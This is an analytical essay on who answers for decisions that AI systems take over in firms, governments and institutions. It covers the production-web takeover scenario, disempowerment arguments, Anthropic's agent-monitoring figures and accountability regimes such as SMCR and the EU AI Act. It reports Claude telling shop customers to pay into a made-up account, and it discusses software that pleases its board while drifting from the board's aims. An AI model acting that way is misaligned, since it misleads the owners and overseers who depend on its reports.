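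Critch tells other versions of the story that end the same way, to show that the outcome depends little on who does what. In one, software replaces engineers before managers. In another, some banks automate and keep the firms as customers, while governments demand detailed reports on how the firms' spending will benefit society. Countries with looser rules then attract more of the firms, and stricter countries relax their rules or lose influence.

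He calls this a robust agent-agnostic process, meaning one that tends to continue no matter who carries out each step. His example is a group walking to a restaurant. Different people may lead at different times, and if one gets distracted, the others keep going and that person catches up. In the production web, competition keeps the process going by eliminating slower producers, and people are slow producers. If one board insisted on reading every major contract, its firm would lose business to firms whose boards did not.

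Critch concludes that making each AI system safe is valuable but probably not enough, and that someone must also reduce competitive pressure or find ways for firms to cooperate. He thinks one could explain the disaster either by the combined actions of many firms, none of them the main cause, or by the competition between them. The second explanation doesn't excuse the boards, because by Dennis Thompson's test each board contributed knowingly.

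Three stories by the same writer can illustrate a process but can't show that it would happen. They also leave out the individual decisions that lead from a well-run automated firm to one that uses up the oxygen.

### Would an obedient machine do this?

Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, challenged Critch on this point in the comments on the post. He argued that a firm whose software did what its shareholders wanted could automate completely, trade with the other firms and produce just as efficiently. It would then use the proceeds as its shareholders wished, and they presumably want to stay alive. If food or oxygen ran short, the software would work as hard to secure them as it had to build factories. An honest automated chief executive would also explain the danger to the board. Christiano thought the problem with the firms in the story was a familiar one, that their software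 did not do what its owners wanted.

Critch replied that software can serve its owners more or less well, and that competition makes it serve them less well. At first the automated chief executive meets the board regularly to check that its decisions are what the board wants. These meetings slow the company down, so the board tells the chief executive to act without them. Even if it warns that its decisions will then suit the board less well, the board tells it to go ahead. Every board wishes the others would stop skipping these meetings, but the boards fail to reach an agreement, and competition law may hinder one.

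Critch also warned against treating a nearly perfect system as perfect, because 0.9999 multiplied by itself a million times is practically zero. This calculation applies only if small failures compound and nobody corrects them.

Christiano was not persuaded. He saw a system that keeps its board happy while drifting further from what the board really wants as a standard example of misalignment. Another commenter said that a few powerful governments could force companies to slow down, and that honest AI advisers would tell those governments what was coming. Critch still put the chance of human extinction from this sort of race at 10 per cent or more.

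Christiano's objection makes the end of the story hard to believe unless the software is badly misaligned. The earlier step, where a board gives up its meetings to save time, requires much weaker assumptions. At the company that He and colleagues studied, people reviewed a smaller share of code changes as output rose, though the pressure came partly from a target that an executive had set and could withdraw.

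### Governments that need their citizens

Kulveit and colleagues extend this reasoning from firms to whole societies. People influence markets and governments deliberately, by choosing what to buy and how to vote. They also have influence because markets and governments can't function without them. In the United States, about 60 per cent of GDP pays for labour, and consumer spending equals about 70 per cent. A government needs taxpayers, officials and soldiers, and Kulveit and colleagues think this need has encouraged governments to extend schooling and political rights. A government also risks being overthrown if it does too much harm to the communities its soldiers come from, because the army may not defend it.

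Some governments already depend less on their citizens because they live mainly on income such as oil revenue. These "rentier states", as political scientists call them, need little tax from their people and can use the revenue to keep the army and the elite loyal. A government that lived on taxes from AI companies might be in a similar position. It could replace lost wages with a payment to everyone, but people would then rely for income on a government that no longer needed them, so Kulveit and colleagues doubt that governments can simply repair the economic damage from automation.

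In the milder future they describe, people may be richer than today and still hold elections, but have less and less influence over what happens. In the worse one, AI systems outbid people for land and energy, and people struggle to afford basic necessities even though the economy looks rich.

Governments listen to people for other reasons too. Pensioners do little paid work, but politicians court them because they vote. Norway was a democracy when it found oil and is still one. Kulveit and colleagues could reply that votes count only as long as officials, judges and soldiers respect the result, and that software might take over much of their work as well.

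In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) objects that such scenarios treat people almost as onlookers. He argues that Kulveit and colleagues include only feedback that makes the problem worse and omit feedback that would slow it down. To resist mechanisation, English textile workers broke power looms in 1811 and 1812, and rioters attacked threshing machines in the 1830s. In 2023 American screenwriters demanded rules on the use of AI. Jedlička points out that many of the workers now under threat are skilled professionals, who may find it easier to organise than the machine-breakers did.

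He also doubts that AI will spread the same way everywhere. The European Union has stronger protection for workers than the United States, and the Chinese Communist Party tightly controls the economy, so countries may end up in very different situations. He expects conflict within countries too, perhaps between people whose living depends on the AI industry and people who have lost theirs to it. He uses "social singularity" to mean an upheaval that people cause because they expect very advanced AI. This upheaval could happen before anyone builds such AI.

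Kulveit and colleagues do ask whether people would notice and coordinate. They answer that companies profiting from AI would use their wealth to influence both governments and public opinion. Jedlička gives good reasons to doubt that this would always work, but his examples don't show that resistance would succeed, and he accepts that the machine-breakers often had only a short-lived effect. Differences between countries could also make matters worse, as in Critch's version, where the firms move to wherever the rules are loosest, and a society that fights over AI may not gain more control over it.

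### Institutions that still have their staff

Hartzog and Silbey think AI can ruin an institution that still has most of its staff. They use "institution" for the shared norms of a field such as medicine, law or education, and "organisation" for a particular hospital, court or university. They call current AI systems "a death sentence for civic institutions" and give three reasons.

Hartzog and Silbey argue that AI erodes expertise because people who hand over skilled work get out of practice. The organisation also loses occasions for one employee to teach another, as the retiring clerk taught her successor. Users become less skilled and less valued when the software is right, and someone has to spend time correcting it when it is wrong. Hartzog and Silbey add that a model trained on past cases predicts well only while nothing else changes, so an organisation that relies on one will find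 it harder to adapt.

They also claim that AI lets an organisation carry out decisions without passing them through people who can question them. In a working hierarchy, one of those people sometimes shows that the rule behind a decision is wrong. When software applies the rule without them, the rule becomes harder to see, and the people it affects have less chance to work out whether it is fair or to resist it.

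Hartzog and Silbey also claim that AI isolates people. Someone who asks a flattering chatbot instead of a colleague for advice gets less practice at handling disagreement. They fear that employees will then lose their sense of shared purpose and stop believing in the roles and rules that hold an institution together.

The argument relies heavily on how AI systems work in general and much less on comparisons of institutions before and after they adopted AI. Some of its examples are also weaker than they look. An earlier draft of the article includes, among AI's failures, the claim that it falsely accused 30,000 Dutch parents of fraud, but officials, not the model, made the rule that ruined those families.

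Indisputably's *Will AI Destroy Institutions?* includes the abstract of a response to Hartzog and Silbey by Andrew Perlman, dean of Suffolk University Law School. He argues that they seem to compare AI with institutions as they ought to be, where courts hold everyone to account and universities inquire freely, but real institutions often fall short of this. For example, someone who can't afford a lawyer has to choose between imperfect help from AI and no help at all. Perlman therefore wants people to judge particular uses of AI in particular institutions.

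Paul Horwitz, who reviewed both papers for Jotwell, notes that Perlman's school is enthusiastic about AI and that Perlman acknowledged using Claude to help draft his response, though neither fact makes the question a bad one. Horwitz sees the dispute as one about how to treat risk. Perlman wants to weigh harms against benefits, while Hartzog and Silbey think the possible damage is too great and too permanent for that. Horwitz suspects that institutions were already in trouble. He argues that newspaper and university leaders had been giving in to staff and students who did not respect their hierarchies, and he compares AI to an accelerant poured on a burning house.

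Perlman's question matters for the benefits office. If clerks with ninety paper files a day never had time to teach each other anything, software can't reduce what they learn from each other, and a chatbot might help the man with the damaged spine write a better appeal. But case-by-case comparisons can miss slow losses. Each applicant might be better off with the chatbot while fewer young lawyers learned to handle appeals, and the shortage of such lawyers might not show for years.

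### How far has any organisation gone?

In 2025 Anthropic let its model Claude run a small shop in its San Francisco office for about a month. Claude chose the stock, set the prices and dealt with customers by chat, while people from Andon Labs, a company that tests AI, did the physical work. Claude sold some goods below cost, gave discounts to customers who talked it into them, and told some people to pay into an account it had made up. The shop lost money. Newer models are far more capable, so the trial is weak evidence of how Claude would do today. But the shop was a business with almost no staff, and its customers found the manager easy to persuade.

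Anthropic's own research work is a more important case. In September 2026 the company published an index of how much of its AI research and development Claude does. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, the index uses a scale from the research group Epoch AI:

| Level | What AI does |
|---|---|
| AL0 | Nothing |
| AL3, "collaborates" | Large parts of a task, under close human direction |
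| AL4, "leads" | Most of a task from a high-level instruction, while a person supervises |
| AL5 | The whole task, with no person involved |

Claude led 26 per cent of the work in August, up from less than 1 per cent in February. More than 90 per cent of the work was at AL3 or above, and none was at AL5.

Anthropic rated itself using internal records, including Slack messages, so outsiders can't easily repeat the assessment. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that the company acknowledged the lack of a standard method and the risk of using AI to evaluate AI-produced work. The definition of "leads" also doesn't specify how closely a person must supervise. A researcher who studies every result and one who approves them all unread could both be supervising work at AL4. An AI company is also probably ahead of most other organisations in automating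 its work, so the figure can't represent firms in general.

About 30,000 agents were working at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform in August. A monitoring program checks all their actions before they take effect. It examined more than a billion decisions that month and blocked about one in 47,000, or more than 21,000 in total. A second program looks at what agents have already done and flags roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, and about 50 cases a week reach a person.

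Business Today reports that one or two in every thousand transcripts are flagged, which implies a weekly total of 50 to 100 million transcripts. The system therefore sends people about one transcript in every one or two million, although staff also see some of the agents' work when they supervise it.

A program that blocks an agent's action does part of what a colleague does when she refuses to help. But the company decides what the program blocks, so it restrains the agents and does little to restrain the people who run the company. At Anthropic, the people who direct and supervise Claude's work can still refuse, leak or resign.

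## Which arrangements keep decisions attributable?

Most remedies restore only one of three things: members' control over decisions, their understanding of them, or outsiders' ability to trace them. If the benefits office hires more staff, its clerks may have time to understand the refusals they sign, but they still can't change the pass mark. If a law makes the director answer for every refusal, the man with the damaged spine knows whom to hold to account, but the clerk still can't tell him why he scored 38.

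### Three ways to handle 480 decisions a day

Romanchuk and Bondar argue that better tools and training can't permanently remove responsibility vacuums, such as when a reviewer receives 480 pull requests a day but has time to understand only 24. They argue that a company therefore has to produce fewer decisions, make someone answer for whole batches or a whole system, or openly let the system decide.

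| Option | What happens to the 480 changes | Who answers for them |
|---|---|---|
| Limit the flow | She reads 24, and only those can take effect | The reviewer, for each change |
| Own the batch | She reads 24 as a sample, and the rest can take effect unread | A batch owner, for the overall result |
| Let the system decide | All that pass the automatic checks take effect | The company |

Limiting how many changes reach the reviewer restores her control and understanding, but it is expensive. Reading all 480 changes would take 160 hours, so the company must employ 20 reviewers or give up 95 per cent of what its agents produce. It could save money by requiring approval only for changes that are hard to undo, the ones Romanchuk and Bondar's argument covers. If 20 of the 480 affect payments, the reviewer can read those and leave the rest to automatic checks. But somebody has to decide which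 changes are hard to undo, and a programmer in a hurry has a reason to label his own harmless. He could also get round a daily limit by putting 20 changes into one pull request.

Romanchuk and Bondar compare the problem to high-frequency trading, where computers trade faster than anyone can supervise. After share prices crashed briefly in May 2010, American regulators introduced new circuit breakers, which halt trading when a price moves too sharply. Circuit breakers limit the damage from a crash, but ordinary trades can still go through without anyone understanding them.

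A batch owner answers for results over a period instead of for each change. Each day, a reviewer reads a sample of 24 of the 480 changes. If 5 per cent of changes are faulty, about 23 faulty ones take effect unread each day. But after 20 working days, the sample contains 480 of 9,600 changes, which is enough to estimate the fault rate to within about two percentage points. The owner can then stop the agents if the rate is too high. The reviewer may be better off too, because she reads 24 changes properly instead of glancing at 480.

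Someone harmed by one of the unread changes would learn who was responsible for the batch and how often such faults occur, but perhaps not why this one happened. Romanchuk and Bondar accept that the company must tolerate some overall risk and create new jobs to manage it. The arrangement becomes a formality if the owner can't stop the agents, or if her bonus depends on never doing so. She would then be in a moral crumple zone, taking the blame for a system she had little real control over.

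If the company lets the system decide, the reviewer no longer signs anything. Romanchuk and Bondar admit that this makes the responsibility vacuum official without filling it, and moves accountability to the company under laws they consider largely undeveloped. The company also loses whatever protection her review gave against mistakes.

Leaving an unread change unsigned is more honest, because a signature suggests a person's judgement when a program may have checked only that the agent had declared itself finished and had no tasks left. But people also say "the system decided" in an accountability sink, so this option is only as good as the means of holding the company accountable.

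### Named managers in British finance

Senior managers at British banks had plenty of authority before the 2008 financial crisis, but a parliamentary commission found in 2013 that they had avoided accountability by claiming ignorance or hiding behind collective decisions. The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), which supervises banks and insurers, quotes the commission's conclusion that "a buck that does not stop with an individual stops nowhere" in its *Evaluation of the Senior Managers and Certification Regime* (2020). The regime has applied to banks since 2016 and now covers most financial firms.

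A regulator must approve people before they take the most senior jobs. Each senior manager has a written statement of responsibilities, and the firm keeps a map of how these fit together. The chief of operations, for example, is responsible for internal operations and technology. Firms must also assign certain duties from a fixed list, such as responsibility for outsourcing. At the bank that refused the nurse, the map should show who is responsible for the lending model, even though nobody chose to refuse her.

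Senior managers must take reasonable steps to carry out their duties. This requirement partly meets Dennis Thompson's objection to blaming whoever is at the top, because the regulator has to examine what the manager did.

In April 2018 the British bank TSB moved its customers to a new IT platform, which immediately began to fail. The problems affected every branch and many of its 5.2 million customers, and TSB did not return to normal until December. Carlos Abarca, the chief information officer, was responsible for the main supplier. He had assured the board that the supplier was ready, although TSB had not obtained enough evidence of this. Nearly five years after the failure, the Prudential Regulation Authority fined him £81,620, after a 30 per cent discount for settling. It and the Financial Conduct Authority had already fined the bank £48.65 million, about 600 times as much.

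Abarca had passed on an assurance without checking it properly, much as a reviewer does when she approves code because an agent reports that the tests passed. The regulator could hold him accountable without finding out who had made each technical mistake, because checking the supplier was his job.

Most of the evidence that the Senior Managers and Certification Regime (SMCR) changes behaviour comes from firms and managers describing themselves. The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) surveyed a sample of 140 firms. About 95 per cent of those that answered said the regime had improved individual behaviour, and 94 per cent of the senior managers who took part reported positive changes. Lindsay Reid, in *Evaluating the outcomes of SMCR*, objects that the survey covered less than a tenth of some 1,500 institutions. A more serious weakness is that firms were telling their own regulator whether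 its rules worked. The PRA found no clear sign that the regime had led firms to cut managers' pay more often, or by more, when things went wrong.

Penalties have been rare. The other regulator, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), opened 37 investigations into individuals under the regime between 2016 and September 2020. It later reported the outcomes of 30 investigations of senior managers closed since the start of 2022. Two ended in a fine or public censure, and 28 without formal action. According to the FCA, another 23 senior managers were still under investigation in late 2024, but poor management or weak systems and controls were the main concern in only six of those cases. The others involved matters such as dishonesty and misleading statements, where a regulator has little need for a map of responsibilities.

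The regime also includes a Duty of Responsibility, which lets regulators act against a senior manager if the firm breaks a rule in her area and she did not take reasonable steps to prevent it. Mondaq's *The King’s Speech*, a legal commentary from May 2026, says that regulators had never brought a case under it. Abarca's fine was for breaking a separate conduct rule. The lack of cases could mean that managers have become more careful, or that regulators find it hard to prove that a manager's steps were unreasonable.

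Firms must certify every year that staff below senior manager level who could cause significant harm are fit for their jobs. HM Treasury's *Reforming the Senior Managers & Certification Regime* (2026) reports that several respondents to a consultation thought the certificate "had become a formality". Large firms described thousands of repeated assessments that took up managers' time without clear benefit. Most responses came from financial firms and their trade bodies, which gain from lighter rules, but the complaint is believable because the problem is the same as with the reviewer who gave approval without reading. A minority of respondents thought certification helped keep individuals below senior manager level accountable.

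The regime also costs firms an estimated £434.5 million a year, and new proposals would cut this by about 53 per cent, according to FCA estimates reported in the law firm Katten's *FCA And PRA Consult On Phase Two Of SM&CR Reforms* (2026). The proposals, which the regulators published on 22 October 2026, would abolish certification. For some senior jobs, firms would do their own checks and then notify the regulator of the appointment. National Law Review's *SM&CR Phase 2* (2026) reports that the chief of operations would still need approval because of the risks from AI and cyber incidents.

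Firms would keep their maps and statements up to date but would no longer routinely send them to the regulators. This would save paperwork, but a regulator may find it harder to tell whether a map produced after a failure is the one the firm used before it. The changes need new legislation, and the bill had passed the Lords and was before the Commons in late November 2026, according to UK Parliament's *Financial Services and Markets Bill* (2026). The regulators hope to make the changes in the second half of 2027, and until then the current regime applies in full.

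Even a well-enforced regime does little to help the loan officer who passes on the model's refusals. His senior manager might insist on a model she can explain to the regulator, which would help him explain it to the nurse. But she might instead satisfy the regulator with test results the loan officer never sees. The PRA asked in its survey how people behaved, so the results don't show whether junior staff understood what their bank was doing.

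### Laws that require a person

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires makers of high-risk systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. An overseer must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, remain aware of automation bias, override the result and stop the system. Another article requires organisations that use such systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. For decisions about benefits, credit and jobs, these duties will start on 2 December 2027, after the same postponement that delayed the right to an explanation.

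Article 14 sets no maximum number of cases per overseer. The benefits office could train its clerk, explain the score on her screen and give her a button to override it, but still send her ninety files a day. Reading those files properly would take 45 hours, so the office would need six or seven clerks instead of one. People who know about automation bias can also still succumb to it. Doctors who had taken a course on AI could still be misled when ChatGPT gave them wrong advice.

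The office could test whether oversight works by mixing 50 files with deliberately wrong scores into a month's work, then removing them before any letters go to applicants. If the clerks correct 40, they are probably reading the files, but if they correct only two, their approvals mean very little, however good their training was. The test is cheap compared with hiring more clerks. But an office that expects a bad result has a reason to avoid it, so a regulator might have to require it.

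Other laws allow software to advise but require a person to decide. European data protection law does this for many important decisions, and a 2026 Californian measure applies the idea to firings by AI alone. Such a rule should give a dismissed worker somebody to question. If the law required a person to decide, the manager who told an Amazon worker that the machine had fired him could not use that as an excuse.

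A rule against dismissing workers by software alone is easy to satisfy on paper. A manager who receives a list of 200 workers below their targets could simply confirm every dismissal, and each would then count as a human decision. The worker can sue or complain about a named person's decision, but that person may know no more about it than the worker does. A stronger rule would require the manager to examine the evidence, record her own reasons and have the power to keep the worker. That takes more time, and a manager under pressure might ask a chatbot to write the reasons.

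Reserving only harmful decisions for people, as Canada does with visa refusals, would reduce the time people spend on review. If 30 of the clerk's 90 files were likely refusals, software could grant the other 60 and people could read the 30. That would take 15 hours, slightly more than two clerks work in a day. The office would make some payments by mistake, but the people signing refusals would have time to understand most of the ones they signed.

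### Making the organisation pay

A law can also make an organisation pay for harm without the victim having to prove that any individual was careless. Under the EU's 2024 Product Liability Directive, someone injured by defective software has to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them. If the technical details make these excessively difficult to prove, a court can presume some of them. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to put the directive into national law. The directive covers injury, damaged property and lost data, so the nurse couldn't use it to claim for her refused loan.

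This kind of liability suits organisations where many people contribute to a decision, because the victim doesn't have to work out whether the supplier's programmers or the analysts who chose the data made the mistake. A company that lets a system decide also can't escape payment by showing that no employee approved the result.

Paying for mistakes can be cheaper than understanding decisions. Suppose a benefits office has to pay £500 for every wrongful refusal. Reading a file properly costs £10 in wages and prevents one wrongful refusal in every hundred files, so it saves an average of £5 in compensation per file. The office saves money by leaving the files unread and paying the victims. If the payment were £1,500, reading would save £15 in compensation per file, and the office would have a reason to give its clerks more time. Applicants are compensated in both cases, but whether the clerks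 understand the decisions depends on the size of the payment.

An organisation can also compensate victims without explaining who was responsible. The Australian government settled with Robodebt's victims more than two years before the Royal Commission reported on who had approved and concealed what. A company that settles quickly may pay its victims fairly and never have to find out which employees could have prevented the harm. TSB paid its customers £32.7 million in redress, but it took a separate investigation to establish what Abarca had failed to do.

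### Letting auditors in

Outside auditors can examine records that an applicant never sees. They can rerun a model, compare its results with the stated rules, and check who had the power to change the model. Illinois's SB 315, a 2026 measure, uses outside audits for AI developers. Audits mainly help outsiders understand and attribute decisions, and can do so before anyone has been harmed enough to sue.

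How much an audit helps depends on what the auditors check. If they check only whether a person approves every refusal, the benefits office will pass, because its log contains an approval for each one. They would learn more by comparing the times of consecutive approvals. ProPublica needed internal documents to report how fast Cigna's doctors signed denials, but an auditor with a right to such records could have calculated a figure from them. Planting errors in the files and checking whether clerks catch them would give better evidence still, since a clerk can leave a file open for half an hour without reading it.

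Auditors can also run short of time, as the outside investigators at OpenAI did, and their terms may exclude important questions. A law could give auditors the right to choose their own questions, but it would have to protect confidential data and provide money for enough specialists. If the organisation chooses and pays its auditor, the auditor has a commercial reason not to be too demanding.

An audit may change little for employees. It could prove that the benefits office's scores are accurate and name the person who set the pass mark, and the clerk might never see the report. It could help her if the auditors asked her which refusals looked wrong and the office had to reply. Colleen Taylor could have told auditors about Robodebt's false debts, but her managers might have ignored the auditors too if they had no duty to reply.

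Auditing gets harder when one organisation's agents deal with another's. Reid and colleagues distinguish systems that one organisation governs entirely, systems that several share under agreed rules, and open environments with no central authority. An organisation has less power to fix problems when it does not govern every agent involved. Suppose the benefits office's agent refuses the man with the damaged spine because a hospital's agent sent it a mistaken summary of his records. The office's auditor can find out what the summary contained, but not how the hospital's agent produced it, unless the two organisations have agreed to let her see the hospital's records.
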